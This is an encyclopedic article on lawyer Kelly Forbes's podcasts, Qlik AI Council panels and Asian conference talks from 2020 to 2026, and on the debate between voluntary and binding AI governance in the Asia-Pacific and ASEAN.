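# Kelly Forbes's talks, panels and interviews on AI governance

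## Forbes, her institute and its podcast interviews up to 2024

Kelly Forbes is a lawyer who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and public bodies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. She co-founded the AI Asia Pacific Institute (AIAPI), a policy organisation, and is its president and executive director. The institute has run an interview podcast since at least 2020.

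Forbes has qualifications in both common law and civil law, according to Development Asia's *Kelly Forbes*, a speaker biography on an Asian Development Bank events site. Common-law countries such as Australia and Singapore develop much of their law through judges' decisions, while civil-law countries such as Brazil rely mainly on written codes. Champions Speakers' *Kelly Forbes*, an agency's promotional profile, lists a Bachelor of Laws from UNICURITIBA, a Brazilian university, and other law qualifications from the University of Auckland and the Queensland University of Technology.

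She has held several posts in the International Law Association, a society of lawyers and scholars. AI Speakers Agency's *Kelly Forbes*, another promotional profile, lists her as a founding member of the association's Singapore branch and as secretary and president of its chapter in Victoria, Australia. She also sits on an advisory committee on personal data in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems at the Dubai International Financial Centre. The centre is a financial free zone with its own commercial laws, so advice given there can influence rules that bind companies. According to Singapore Technology Week's *Kelly Forbes*, she also advises the data software company Qlik on the responsible development of AI products.

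The AI Asia Pacific Institute has described its purpose in two ways. In its *Trustworthy AI Report 2023*, it set out to address the "social, legal and ethical risks" of AI through international cooperation. The Development Asia biography for Forbes's September 2024 talk describes her as strengthening the region's economies through responsible development and adoption of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Kelly Forbes* has almost the same sentence, which suggests that the institute supplied it. The emphasis shifted from risk in 2023 to growth in the later biographies, though these are publicity lines and a development bank's audience would expect to hear about growth.

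### Soft law and binding law

Soft law consists of guidelines and voluntary standards that no court enforces. Binding law, or hard law, creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Australia had both in 2023. Its AI Ethics Framework of 2019 contains eight principles, including fairness, privacy and accountability, but a company can disregard them without breaking the law. The Privacy Act 1988 is binding, and AIAPI noted that the Australian privacy regulator had used it against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had taken people's photos from social media without permission.

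AIAPI placed most of the region closer to soft law than to binding regulation. Japan's economy ministry concluded in 2021 that binding requirements across all AI systems were unnecessary for the time being. It doubted that such rules would control the risks and feared that they would hold back innovation. China, by contrast, brought in binding rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in August 2023. The generative AI measures covered services available to the public in China, but not research institutions or systems meant for use abroad.

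The institute thought the choice of approach depended on a country's regulatory philosophy, stage of AI development and social concerns, and did not say which approach was better. It also observed that governments tend to promote AI before they regulate it comprehensively, so richer countries may regulate first and poorer ones may be able to learn from them. Fong (2023), a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, found that existing strategies in Southeast Asia concentrated on economic growth, skills, and ethics and governance frameworks. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed its own voluntary AI guide in February 2024.

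### The podcast's first three seasons

The podcast's exact start date is uncertain, but it began no later than 2020, since its eighth episode, an interview with the Australian lawyer and writer Lizzie O'Shea, was about technology in the COVID-19 pandemic. The table follows the AI Asia Pacific Institute's show notes and, for the later dates, its episode list.

| Season | Episodes | Dates | Subject | Interviewer |
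|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–28 | Up to the end of 2020 | AI ethics, law and business | Not named |
| 2 | 29–36 | From January 2021 | Legal, ethical and social implications of AI | Kelly Forbes |
| 3 | 37–39 | From October 2021 | Algorithmic decisions and their effect on people | Guest interviewers |
| 4 | 40–44 | 2022, ending 17 October | Cooperation and AI governance in the Asia-Pacific | Not named |
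| 5 | 45–47 | 16 to 31 May 2023 | Regulating ChatGPT | Not named |
| 6 | 48–51 | 27 August to 24 October 2024 | AI in the Pacific Islands | Not named |

Season 2 is the only season that Kelly Forbes clearly hosted. In its trailer, AIAPI invited listeners to join her for the new episodes. She may well have conducted interviews in other seasons too, but the notes don't show that she asked the questions in them. For season 2, the notes quote a line or two from most guests and nothing from Forbes.

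The first season's topics ranged from smart cities and hiring software to the criminal law of brain implants. Several guests were already impatient with statements of principle. Merve Hickok, an AI ethics consultant, said that her field was "calling for implementation". Antonio Feraco of the testing company TÜV SÜD discussed a quality framework that might one day support certification of AI systems.

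Hilary Sutcliffe, who runs the London non-profit SocietyInside and directs a project on trust in the governance of technology, discussed soft law directly in season 2. She told the podcast that unless people see soft law working, "societal trust is not going to follow". She was setting a condition for soft law, not rejecting it. Publishing a code would not be enough, because the public can only see it working if somebody checks whether companies follow it and reports the results. A government that chose guidelines to avoid the cost of enforcement may still have to pay much of that cost.

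Irakli Beridze, who headed the AI and robotics centre at UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, came on to discuss global governance. He argued that the growing digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology, "could be as dangerous as the climate crises". That comparison is hard to test, and the notes give no figures for it, but the divide within the Asia-Pacific is easier to show. AIAPI's 2023 report cited a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights of governments' readiness to use AI in public services. Singapore, South Korea and Australia were in the top ten, and Cambodia was 132nd of 181. A government ranked that low probably has few specialists to negotiate global rules or apply them afterwards.

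People in the field also disagree about when regulators should act. Jake Taylor, a physicist who had worked in the White House science office, appeared with Alan Ho of Google's quantum computing team. They preferred to work from harms rather than risks, with people dealing with a technology's problems as they deploy it. Thailand's draft decree of 2022 instead sorted AI systems by risk, applying closer scrutiny to the riskier ones and prohibiting some. The harms approach avoids rules against dangers that never appear, but somebody has to be harmed before the evidence exists.

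In Season 3, the podcast interviewed guests about one industry at a time. David Hardoon, the first chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, had led the work on the bank's principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI. He and the engineer Hardeep Arora discussed how a firm might put such principles into practice. David Berend, who was leading work on an AI security standard in Singapore, predicted that "regulation is coming". A technical standard like his starts out voluntary, but a legislature can later require companies to meet it.

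### The five-country comparison of 2022

Season 4 grew out of an AIAPI publication, *2022 Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Asia-Pacific Region*, which covered Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. The publication was the second in an annual series. The institute uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. Its web page *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which invites people to take a 2021 survey on the subject, defines "robust" as safe, secure and reliable. The requirement that AI be lawful complicates any comparison between countries because laws differ, and the same facial recognition product could qualify in one country and fail in another.

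AIAPI assessed each of the five countries' best practices, opportunities and challenges, and prospects for collaboration. It wanted to describe each national approach and find what the five had in common, as a starting point for regional and international cooperation. It reasoned that AI crosses borders, so countries acting separately would struggle to make it trustworthy. Australia's industry department later made the same argument on economic grounds, in a passage AIAPI quoted in 2023. The department said that a small, open economy depends on AI systems that companies supply worldwide, and that rules inconsistent with other countries' could limit its access to them.

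Two episodes covered the report's findings, one on Singapore, South Korea and Japan and the other on Australia and India. Three interviews followed, with Arunima Sarkar on India, Wan Sie Lee on Singapore, and Seongwook Heo, a law professor at Seoul National University and former judge, on South Korea. The notes for these episodes repeat the report's aims but leave out its conclusions.

The institute's report the following year, which dropped India and widened the survey to thirteen countries, suggests that governments agreed more on aims than on legal method. Fairness and accountability recur in the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean principles, but the instruments differ a good deal. Singapore had released AI Verify, a testing framework that lets organisations check their systems against recognised principles. Japan favoured having private bodies design, monitor and enforce the rules.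 A committee of South Korea's parliament had approved a bill that combined support for the industry with ethical principles, while Australia was relying on existing laws and voluntary measures and asking the public what to do next. Countries in that position can share test methods and experience fairly easily, but would find it much harder to agree on a common set of binding duties.

### The 2023 series on regulating ChatGPT

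ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, reached 100 million users within two months. AIAPI responded with season 5 of its podcast, *Examining Regulation for ChatGPT*. The institute intended the three episodes to study ChatGPT and its risks and arrive at tangible recommendations for regulators and policymakers. The show notes describe the guests' careers but don't include a transcript or identify the interviewer. The guests' other appearances are better evidence of their views on regulation that spring, but they cover only two of the four guests.

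Toby Walsh and Stuart Russell appeared together on 16 May 2023 in a conversation recorded as the AI Asia Pacific Institute's *Examining Regulation for ChatGPT* (2023), which runs for an hour and a quarter. Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig.

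Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI experiments. In a separate interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that developers had built a powerful technology, that nobody had developed the regulation to go with it, and that governments move more slowly than the technology. He argued that a pause on developing and releasing still more powerful models would let regulation catch up. He thought people had misunderstood the letter as a ban on AI research.

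The argument for a pause depends on what governments would do with the time. Six months is short for a legislature. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and negotiations were still going on when the podcast series came out. A pause also has to cover every developer near the frontier, or it mostly benefits those who ignore it. Russell can be right that rules were lagging behind AI systems even if six months would not have solved the problem.

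Walsh's position is less well documented. Publicity for Griffith University's *Navigating Artificial Intelligence*, a public conversation with the journalist Kerry O'Brien, calls him "a strong advocate for limits" on AI. Both he and Russell had also worked for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. That doesn't show that they wanted the same for chatbots, because a weapons ban prohibits a use that lawyers can define, while a chatbot has many uses, most of them harmless. The pause letter avoided this difficulty by targeting the power of the model rather than its uses.

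Pedro Domingos followed on 23 May. He is an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington and the author of *The Master Algorithm*, a book on machine learning. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information and digital ethics with posts at Oxford and Bologna, closed the series on 31 May. AIAPI did not summarise either man's view of regulation, and its notes don't show whether either responded to Russell and Walsh.

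In its 2023 interviews, AIAPI sought advice from three computer scientists and a philosopher. Only Walsh was based in the Asia-Pacific, and none of the four was interviewed as a serving regulator. The year before, the institute had interviewed people specifically about Singapore, India and South Korea. The 2023 guests were well placed to explain what ChatGPT could do and what might go wrong, but perhaps less well placed to judge what a ministry in Phnom Penh or Jakarta could enforce.

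AIAPI also published a briefing note in 2023, *ChatGPT and Other Generative AI Systems*, which it described as an outline of critical risks and potential concerns. Later that year, AIAPI cited the note in its Trustworthy AI report for a list of risks: disinformation, privacy, bias, and intellectual property problems including copyright infringement. The report then made four recommendations of its own to governments.

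The first recommendation was for governments to involve academia, industry and civil society, for instance by funding research on AI ethics or setting up forums. The second was to maintain public trust by consulting on proposed rules, stating their objectives and building a clear system to monitor compliance and assign responsibility. The third was to take part in international forums and watch what other jurisdictions do. The last was to treat regulation as iterative, with room for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), broad principles and self-regulation.

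That last recommendation responds to the problem that worried Russell, but he wanted developers to slow down until the rules were ready. AIAPI wanted rules loose enough to keep changing as the technology moved on, and did not ask for a pause. Its approach is easier for a government to adopt because it needs no agreement among rival companies or countries, but it gives a regulator little to use against a developer who releases a dangerous system in the meantime. The report's second and fourth recommendations call for monitoring compliance and imposing responsibility, but also for encouraging self-regulation. The report does not say which should prevail when a company regulates itself badly, a problem Sutcliffe had warned about two years earlier.

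None of this is reliable evidence of Forbes's personal opinion. The report's acknowledgements list two research interns, Joseph Negrine and Ruby Liptak, for research and preparation, and the law academic Wendy Bonython for help with editing. The wording is the institute's, though Forbes led the institute when it published the report and probably broadly agreed with it.

### Forbes as a guest, and the Pacific season

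Forbes was the guest on an episode of *Justice Matters*, a podcast by Timothy Buxton in Australia. The title of the undated episode, listed as Audible's *Kelly Forbes*, is a question about whether AI will create a better future or destroy the world. According to the podcast's summary, the two discussed the need for AI systems that are transparent, explainable, accountable and in line with human values, and Forbes gave examples of AI already helping to reduce inequality in access to healthcare and education. The summary does not include her answer to the title question or mention any choice between soft and binding law. A demand for accountable AI is compatible with either kind of law.

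AIAPI's own podcast returned in August 2024, after a break of more than a year, with a season on the Pacific Islands that drew on the institute's annual report, *The State of Artificial Intelligence in the Pacific Islands*. According to the AIAPI episode list, Karaitiana Taiuru (spelled "Tairu" there) spoke about balancing the preservation of cultural heritage with the adoption of new technology, Roger Spitz discussed climate resilience, and Zulfiya Forsythe discussed the benefits and difficulties of AI more generally. The fiftieth episode, with Henry Dobson, returned to Hickok's complaint from the first season. Organisations now had many ethical principles for AI, and the conversation focused on the difficulty of applying them all and the gap between theory and practice.

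## Panels with the Qlik AI Council, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, Forbes became an adviser to Qlik, which sells software for combining, checking and analysing business data. That month the company announced an AI Council of four outside advisers to guide its research, inform its product plans and teach its leaders and employees about AI (Qlik, 2024). Qlik says the council also advises customers and partners on subjects that include new legislation.

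On the council, Forbes covers public policy. Rumman Chowdhury co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates algorithms, and used to lead Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. Nina Schick is an author and adviser on generative AI and geopolitics. Michael Bronstein is the DeepMind Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Oxford. In early 2026, Qlik added a fifth member, Mark Relph, a director at the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS).

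The council members made their public remarks in settings that Qlik arranged or helped to pay for. Forbes advises Qlik and has spoken at its annual conference, Qlik Connect. Qlik did not say in its launch announcement whether it pays the council. Relph runs AWS's strategy for its partner companies in data and AI, according to Qlik's *Mark Relph*, and Qlik sells some of its products through the AWS marketplace. The video studio theCUBE, which filmed the panels, was a paid media partner of the conference. Its parent company, SiliconANGLE, discloses this in *Qlik Council looks to accelerate responsible adoption of enterprise AI* (2024) and says that sponsors have no editorial control.

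The members' claims may still be true, but nobody was there to question them about Qlik's own record. SiliconANGLE's *Qlik AI Council sets the bar for ethical, human-centered AI* (2025) called the council a watchdog, but a watchdog needs some way to act on what it finds, and Qlik has not announced any power for the council to delay a product or publish an objection.

### The June 2024 panel

The four original members appeared together twice at Qlik Connect 2024 in Orlando, Florida. Jozi Gist's *Stellar line up at Qlik Connect 2024 charts future of data* (2024) previewed their conference session, "The Big AI Conversation", with Katie Linendoll as moderator. They also gave an interview to John Furrier of theCUBE. There is no published transcript of either, only a video of the interview and the quotations SiliconANGLE selected from it.

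Forbes wanted AI "deployed in sectors that really matter", such as climate change. She argued that the world has very little time left to reach its sustainability goals and that AI could speed up the work. She probably meant the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which governments aim to meet by 2030. In the quoted remarks, she didn't explain how AI would help. AI can improve weather forecasts and help balance electricity grids, but data centres also use a lot of power, so its effect on the climate depends on which uses grow. Companies mostly choose uses that are profitable, so Forbes's hope depends on somebody making the socially valuable ones profitable too.

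Bronstein worried that if people get used to AI in creative and intellectual work, "we will lose our skills". He presented this as a slightly apocalyptic scenario rather than a forecast. His fear and Forbes's hope are compatible up to a point, since a society could use AI heavily in climate research and sparingly in fiction. But skills can fade in the important sectors too. A climate scientist who leaves the modelling to a machine for ten years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong.

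Schick and Chowdhury were more concerned with who controls the technology. Schick expected AI to affect billions of people in a very personal way and so become a political issue, including the question of "one's own digital sovereignty", roughly a person's control over their digital life. Chowdhury wanted people to have a "right to repair" their own AI systems, a phrase consumer campaigners use for the right to fix a phone or a tractor without going back to the manufacturer. She thought tools that let people build software without writing code made this more realistic. Vendors would have to open up their products to allow such repairs, and a user who can repair an AI system can probably also remove its safeguards. SiliconANGLE did not quote any of the four on whether Qlik's products should come with such a right.

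In her other statement from the event, published in a press release, Forbes said that businesses "must adopt responsible and sustainable data practices" so that AI contributes to long-term growth and the well-being of society (Qlik, 2024). She added that this would reduce risks and build trust. She did not define sustainable data practices, which could mean storing data with less energy or collecting it in ways the public will continue to accept. In the same release, Chowdhury made the more easily applied point that an AI system is more likely to perpetuate bias without accurate, diverse and secure data.

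In the release, the council also jointly warns that companies with poor data will either hesitate to adopt AI and fall behind, or rush into it and suffer bad decisions, regulatory breaches and financial losses. Both predictions are plausible, and both give companies a reason to buy from Qlik, which sells tools for putting data in order.

### The May 2025 panel

theCUBE (2025) published a transcript of the next interview, which makes it the best record of Forbes's views from these events. Bob Laliberte interviewed Forbes, Schick and Chowdhury, while Bronstein was absent. The conference's main subject had moved from generative AI to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions.

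Forbes mainly argued that foundations have to come before adoption. She said the council advises on the safeguards, boundaries and foundations that let a company adopt AI properly, though in that answer she gave no example of a product that Qlik had changed as a result. Laliberte took "foundation" to mean mostly good data, while Forbes also included governance and responsible AI. Schick agreed with Forbes and said the practical bottlenecks were how a company organises itself, how it structures its data and which partners it has.

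A company often learns what foundations it needs by trying something. A year later, Qlik's chief executive, Mike Capone, said in SiliconANGLE's *Three insights you might have missed from theCUBE's coverage of Qlik Connect* (2026) that customers often have to fail before they accept the need for a trusted data platform. Forbes left some room for this. She wanted people to keep learning as the technology changed, which suggests that a company would keep rebuilding its foundations. Learning by failing is acceptable for a low-risk use, such as summarising internal documents, but not for a system that approves loans.

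#### Training and human oversight

Forbes thought that training largely decides whether employees accept AI. She cited a recent study comparing organisations that trained their staff while introducing AI with those that did not. By her account, the organisations that did not train staff became less efficient, because employees feared for their jobs and resisted the new tools or never learned to use them well.

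She did not name the study or give its author, sample size, industry or measure of efficiency, so readers cannot identify it from her description or check the result. Even if she reported the result correctly, it may not show that training caused the difference, because companies that pay for training may also have better managers and choose better software. Resistance is also only one explanation for the losses, since willing employees can waste time on a tool they don't understand.

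The three panellists responded differently to the fear of job loss. Chowdhury repeated the saying that AI won't take your job but somebody using AI will, and said she didn't mean to scare anyone. Schick told employees to learn the tools but called some of their fears legitimate. Forbes said that "how we are responding" to the technology matters, not its effects on people. In the transcript, she prefaces the remark with "as it was said today", so she was at least partly repeating an earlier speaker. SiliconANGLE omitted those words a month later and attributed the line to her alone.

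Taken literally, the remark puts too much of the burden on the employee. Training helps someone whose job changes, but does much less for someone whose employer no longer needs a person to do the job. Forbes later said that governments have different expectations about AI's effect on labour, so she probably thinks the effect matters.

She mentioned human oversight in passing while describing the study. Oversight is a principle that appears "again and again" as a way to reduce risk, she said, and people need to know how to use the technology well. She did not develop the link between the two, but it is a strong one. A law can require a person to approve each decision an AI system makes, but the approval will be worth little if that person can't recognise a bad decision. Bronstein's worry from the year before therefore becomes a practical problem, because the skills people lose by relying on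 AI may be the ones they need to supervise it.

Laliberte described a team of network engineers whose AI tool attributed a fault to DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The engineers laughed, worked on the problem all weekend and found that the fault was in DNS. Although they were skilled, their oversight made the result worse. Supervising an AI system well also requires knowing when to believe it, which general training in how to use the software may not teach.

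Qlik executives have since suggested that a company might eventually stop needing human oversight. In theCUBE (2026), Chris Powell, the chief marketing officer, described how leading organisations build human expertise into their AI agents before taking people out of the process. Forbes had described oversight as a lasting principle. The two positions are compatible for routine work such as rerouting a parcel, but they conflict once an agent makes decisions that a regulator expects a person to answer for.

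#### Local context and artificial general intelligence

Forbes also said that deployment will look very different "depending on the local context for each company". She meant differences in sector and customers, not countries. A hospital and a retailer can buy the same software but need different staff, checks and data. This fits her praise for bringing several disciplines together, since programmers alone are unlikely to know how a hospital ward works. Chowdhury made the same case for including executives and policymakers.

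At the end, Laliberte asked where the conversation would be in a year. Forbes called the technology "quite unpredictable" and turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. She said that even the leading experts can't tell whether or when it is coming, and that anyone who makes a firm statement about it is probably not completely certain. She advised preparing for a very different world anyway and trying to keep up.

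Schick was far more confident. She was "pretty certain" that capabilities would leap because of the scale of investment and the competition among countries, among leading AI laboratories and among new companies built around AI. Both women could be right, since Schick predicted a direction and Forbes declined to give a date for AGI. Schick's forecast is more useful to a company, which has to decide how much to spend next year whether or not anyone can date AGI. Her forecast also held up well. In August 2026, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents.

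### Whether governance had matured by 2025

Forbes said at the start and end of the 2025 interview that AI governance was maturing. She said that conversations about governance and responsible AI were becoming "more normal and very mature", which is a claim about what people discuss, not what companies have in place.

Qlik (2025) reported less encouraging figures the same week. In research by the market analysts IDC, 80 per cent of enterprises planned to deploy agentic AI, but only 12 per cent felt ready to support autonomous decisions at scale. Forbes also contributed a statement to that press release, saying that regulators were not waiting for companies to catch up and that compliance had become "a competitive differentiator" as well as a legal shield. That is true while some companies comply and others don't. Once every rival in a market must follow the same rule, the advantage goes to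 the firm that can comply at the lowest cost, which will often be the largest.

The fuller figures come from a survey of more than 200 technology decision-makers, which Enterprise Technology Research conducted in August 2025 for the vendor Qlik (2025). SiliconANGLE repeated some of the eight-month-old results at the 2026 conference.

| Finding in Qlik's survey, August 2025 | Share of respondents |
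|---|---|
| Have committed budget to agentic AI | 97% |
| Have a formal AI strategy (37% in 2024) | 69% |
| Expect to need three to five years to reach scale | 46% |
| Are confident in their internal expertise | 42% |
| Have a defined way to measure return on investment | 19% |
| Have fully deployed agentic AI | 18% |

The rise in formal strategies supports Forbes, since companies that had only been talking about AI in 2024 were writing plans for it a year later. The low confidence in expertise also supports her, because it suggests that the training she called for had not yet happened. The 18 per cent figure is harder to interpret. A company may be slow to deploy agents because it has no governance, or because it has good governance and its risk managers are being careful. Qlik mainly blamed poor data, the problem its products address.

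In a newer survey, from August 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. The two surveys don't measure the same thing, because "scaling" is a looser standard than "fully deployed". McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells advice on AI. Neither set of figures shows how many companies test their agents after launch or can stop one that misbehaves, which would be better measures of mature governance than budgets or deployment.

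### The April 2026 statement on policy fragmentation

Forbes does not appear to have had a prominent speaking role at Qlik Connect 2026, held on 13–15 April in Kissimmee, Florida. Chowdhury was the only council member in the expanded keynote programme that Qlik announced. TheCUBE's speaker list (2026) includes nobody from the council, and theCUBE did not repeat the panel interview of the previous two years. Forbes may have spoken at a smaller session. Her known contribution is a short written statement that Qlik released on 9 April with statements from the other four members.

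Forbes said, "Policy fragmentation is becoming an operating reality for global companies." The term refers to countries setting different and changing rules for AI. She said that markets have different expectations about transparency, the effect on labour, oversight and acceptable use, and that they are moving at different speeds. She advised companies to treat coordination and adaptability as "core capabilities from the start".

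She gave no example, but a company might use one AI system to sort job applications in several countries. One government requires it to tell applicants about the software, another wants a person to review every rejection, and a third changes its rules a year after the launch. The company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, which is simple but expensive, or adjust the system for each market, which requires tracking every law. Following the strictest rule fails when rules conflict, for instance if one country requires the company to keep records that another requires it to delete. Forbes did not say which approach she prefers, or whether "coordination" means departments working together or companies working with regulators.

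In earlier years, her institute had looked for common ground among the region's governments. In this statement she treated their differences as something companies have to manage, which is sensible advice because companies can't change the laws themselves.

The claim was also convenient for Qlik, which within days launched an AI Sovereignty Initiative that offers customers more control over where their data sits and how they govern it. In its closing announcement, Qlik (2026) again referred to "increasingly fragmented policy". Schick had used "sovereignty" in 2024 for something that belongs to a person, but by 2026 it was part of a product for businesses. Still, policy was already fragmented in 2023, when China's rules were binding and Japan's were voluntary.

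While Forbes warned companies about changing rules, Chowdhury was concerned that an AI system may not work as documented. She said many organisations "still treat governance as a document set", an approach she expected to fail under real pressure. She wanted companies to evaluate their AI systems continuously, under real conditions, with clear signals of when a system is and isn't reliable. A company with legal advice in every market could still fail to notice that its hiring software has started to reject good candidates.

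Chowdhury's advice is easier to check, because an auditor can ask for last month's test results but would struggle to decide whether a company is adaptable. Continuous evaluation would also partly achieve what Forbes wants, because regulators in several countries could receive the same evidence about errors or bias. Testing can measure how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes, but each government must still decide whether the police may use it at all.

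## Talks at conferences in Asia, 2024 to 2026

At conferences in Asia, Forbes spoke to development officials as well as companies. On 24 September 2024 she gave a talk in Manila at the Asian Development Bank (ADB), which lends to and advises governments in Asia and the Pacific. The talk, *The Responsible Use and Development of AI in Asean* (Forbes, 2024), was part of Digital x ADB, a yearly event for the bank's staff, consultants, contractors and partners. Some of them help decide what the bank funds and what it advises ministries to do, so a speaker there may influence policy without addressing a government directly.

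Forbes spoke in a 70-minute session on infrastructure and skills. The programme in ADB (2024) lists three other speakers: Vivek Vasistha of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, on infrastructure for AI adoption and economic development; Trisha Suresh of LinkedIn, the recruitment and training platform, on skills and the workforce; and Steven Shiau of the National Center for High-performance Computing, on how Taipei built a national AI ecosystem. All three had a professional interest in the investment the session was meant to encourage. A fuller programme from ADB lists a fifth speaker, Atsuko Okuda of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

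Forbes's talk was the only one with responsible use in its title. Responsible use belongs in a discussion of infrastructure because decisions about infrastructure come early and are hard to reverse. For example, a health ministry that has already moved its patient records to one company's cloud is in a weak position to set conditions.

The bank held a separate session on ethics and governance later that afternoon. Peter Brimble, the chair of AIAPI's board, represented AIAPI alongside speakers from the Alan Turing Institute, Google DeepMind and UNESCO. In *Building Responsible AI Ecosystems in the Asia Pacific Region*, Brimble (2024) called for "comprehensive regulations" on AI ethics, data privacy and accountability. He recommended enforcing audits and ethical standards in critical areas such as healthcare, finance and education, and setting up ethics boards, independent oversight bodies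 and regulatory sandboxes. He also wanted investment in digital infrastructure for rural and underserved people, retraining for workers whom automation might displace, and consistent data protection laws across the region.

This is firmer than the institute's report from the previous year, which encouraged self-regulation, because an enforced audit is no longer soft law. Brimble doesn't specify in his slides who would carry out the audits or what would happen to a company that failed one. He also doesn't choose between a single regional law and national laws with common standards, though his wish to harmonise data protection laws suggests the second.

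Brimble's most practical proposal was for "AI Technical Assistance Facilities" to help countries build the institutions and rules they need. ADB was the right audience because it already pays for technical assistance. Without that help, a small ministry could pass a law requiring audits but have nobody able to understand the results. Forbes spoke separately and on a different subject, so she did not necessarily support his proposal.

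### What the ASEAN Guide asks for

Brimble's proposals went well beyond what Southeast Asian governments had agreed. ASEAN had endorsed its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics that February. ADB (2026) lists the Guide's seven principles, under which AI should be understandable, fair, secure against attack and misuse, and reliable. It should also serve human needs and protect personal data, and someone should be accountable for its results. The Guide also has four practical components, which the right-hand column of the table applies to an invented bank that uses AI to assess loan applications.

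| Component of the ASEAN Guide | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Internal governance structures and measures | Make a named manager answerable for the system and train the staff who use it |
| Level of human involvement in decisions | Let the system approve small loans but have a loan officer review refusals |
| Operations management | Check the data, test the system for errors and bias, and keep monitoring it |
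| Stakeholder interaction and communication | Tell applicants that the bank uses AI and give them a way to query a decision |

The second component matters most for applicants, and the Guide leaves it to the company. The company is supposed to consider how likely and how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be. But the company also saves money by removing people from the process, so it has a reason to judge the harm small.

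*From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) described the Guide as a practical guide for organisations that develop or deploy AI commercially, "as opposed to a policy playbook for governments". The Guide does not cover military uses. Its advice to governments is mostly about building capacity, such as training workers and funding research. For the region, it recommends further guidelines on generative AI and an ASEAN working group to oversee AI governance initiatives, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. The generative AI guidelines came in January 2025, when ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expanded Guide and a Responsible AI Roadmap.

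Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's secretary-general, called the original Guide a "baseline standard" in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025). This is an official view, but a baseline is usually a minimum that everybody has to meet, and no company has to follow the Guide.

### Why ASEAN did not copy the European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, imposes duties on companies and provides for enforcement. ASEAN could not have passed a similar law the same way, because its members keep full control of their own laws, whereas the EU has a parliament that makes law for its members and a court that can enforce it. Even if every government in the region had wanted binding rules, they would have had to negotiate a treaty or each pass their own laws.

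ASEAN (2024) reported a discussion in which officials from Indonesia's communications ministry and from MyDigital Malaysia, a government digital agency, explained why most ASEAN members preferred voluntary rules. They said governments were still learning how widely different sectors used AI and lacked the technical capacity to regulate it. If governments chose voluntary rules because they were still learning, the case for those rules weakens as they learn.

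Other writers give reasons that would last longer. Wang (2024), in *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation*, emphasised innovation and sensitivity to different cultures, and described the ASEAN approach as "defying" the EU's Act. That word is too strong, because ASEAN had no obligation to follow the Act, which entered into force six months after the Guide came out. LawTech.Asia argues more mildly that the Act comes from a fundamentally different context and that the ASEAN Guides take account of Southeast Asia's economic, social and cultural conditions.

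### Voluntary or binding rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is that countries and firms with few resources can take part. ASEAN includes Singapore, which has published AI governance frameworks for years, and countries with few specialists of any kind. According to the Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in Southeast Asia*, micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 97 per cent of the region's businesses. Unlike a bank, a shop with six staff that uses a chatbot to answer customers can't employ a compliance team. Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, credited the voluntary framework with letting countries tailor governance to their own circumstances. Trajano, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also called the region's progress "uneven yet gaining ground".

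Supporters of the approach don't think publishing a guide is enough. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* favours soft governance but warns that without follow-through it "could slip into insignificance". It suggests a regional review of how members apply the principles, a national AI office in each country, and money and technical help for the poorer ones. ASEAN's leaders took a step in this direction in October 2025 by establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. ASEAN (2026) describes the network as the means of carrying out the Responsible AI Roadmap, which is less than a review of each member's record.

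The case for binding rules is that the companies that most need rules are the least likely to follow voluntary ones. A lender that profits from opaque decisions, for example, has little reason to follow the ASEAN Guide. The Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in ASEAN* (2024), which summarises a discussion held in the Guide's first months, called voluntary frameworks a starting point and reported growing agreement that enforceable ones were becoming vital. The institute did not say how many participants agreed or which rules they wanted enforced.

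Vietnam was the first country in the region to pass a binding AI law, which has four tiers of risk. BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* reports that the Philippines said it would propose a legal framework for all of ASEAN when it chaired the group in 2026. The consultancy also saw countries quietly competing over whose national approach would influence the region, with Singapore well ahead on voluntary frameworks.

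ASEAN is willing to make binding agreements on digital matters. It has been preparing a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which it expects to be the first binding regional agreement of its kind. But an agreement can bind governments on digital trade without requiring any company to test an AI system, and governments accept duties more easily when they promise more trade.

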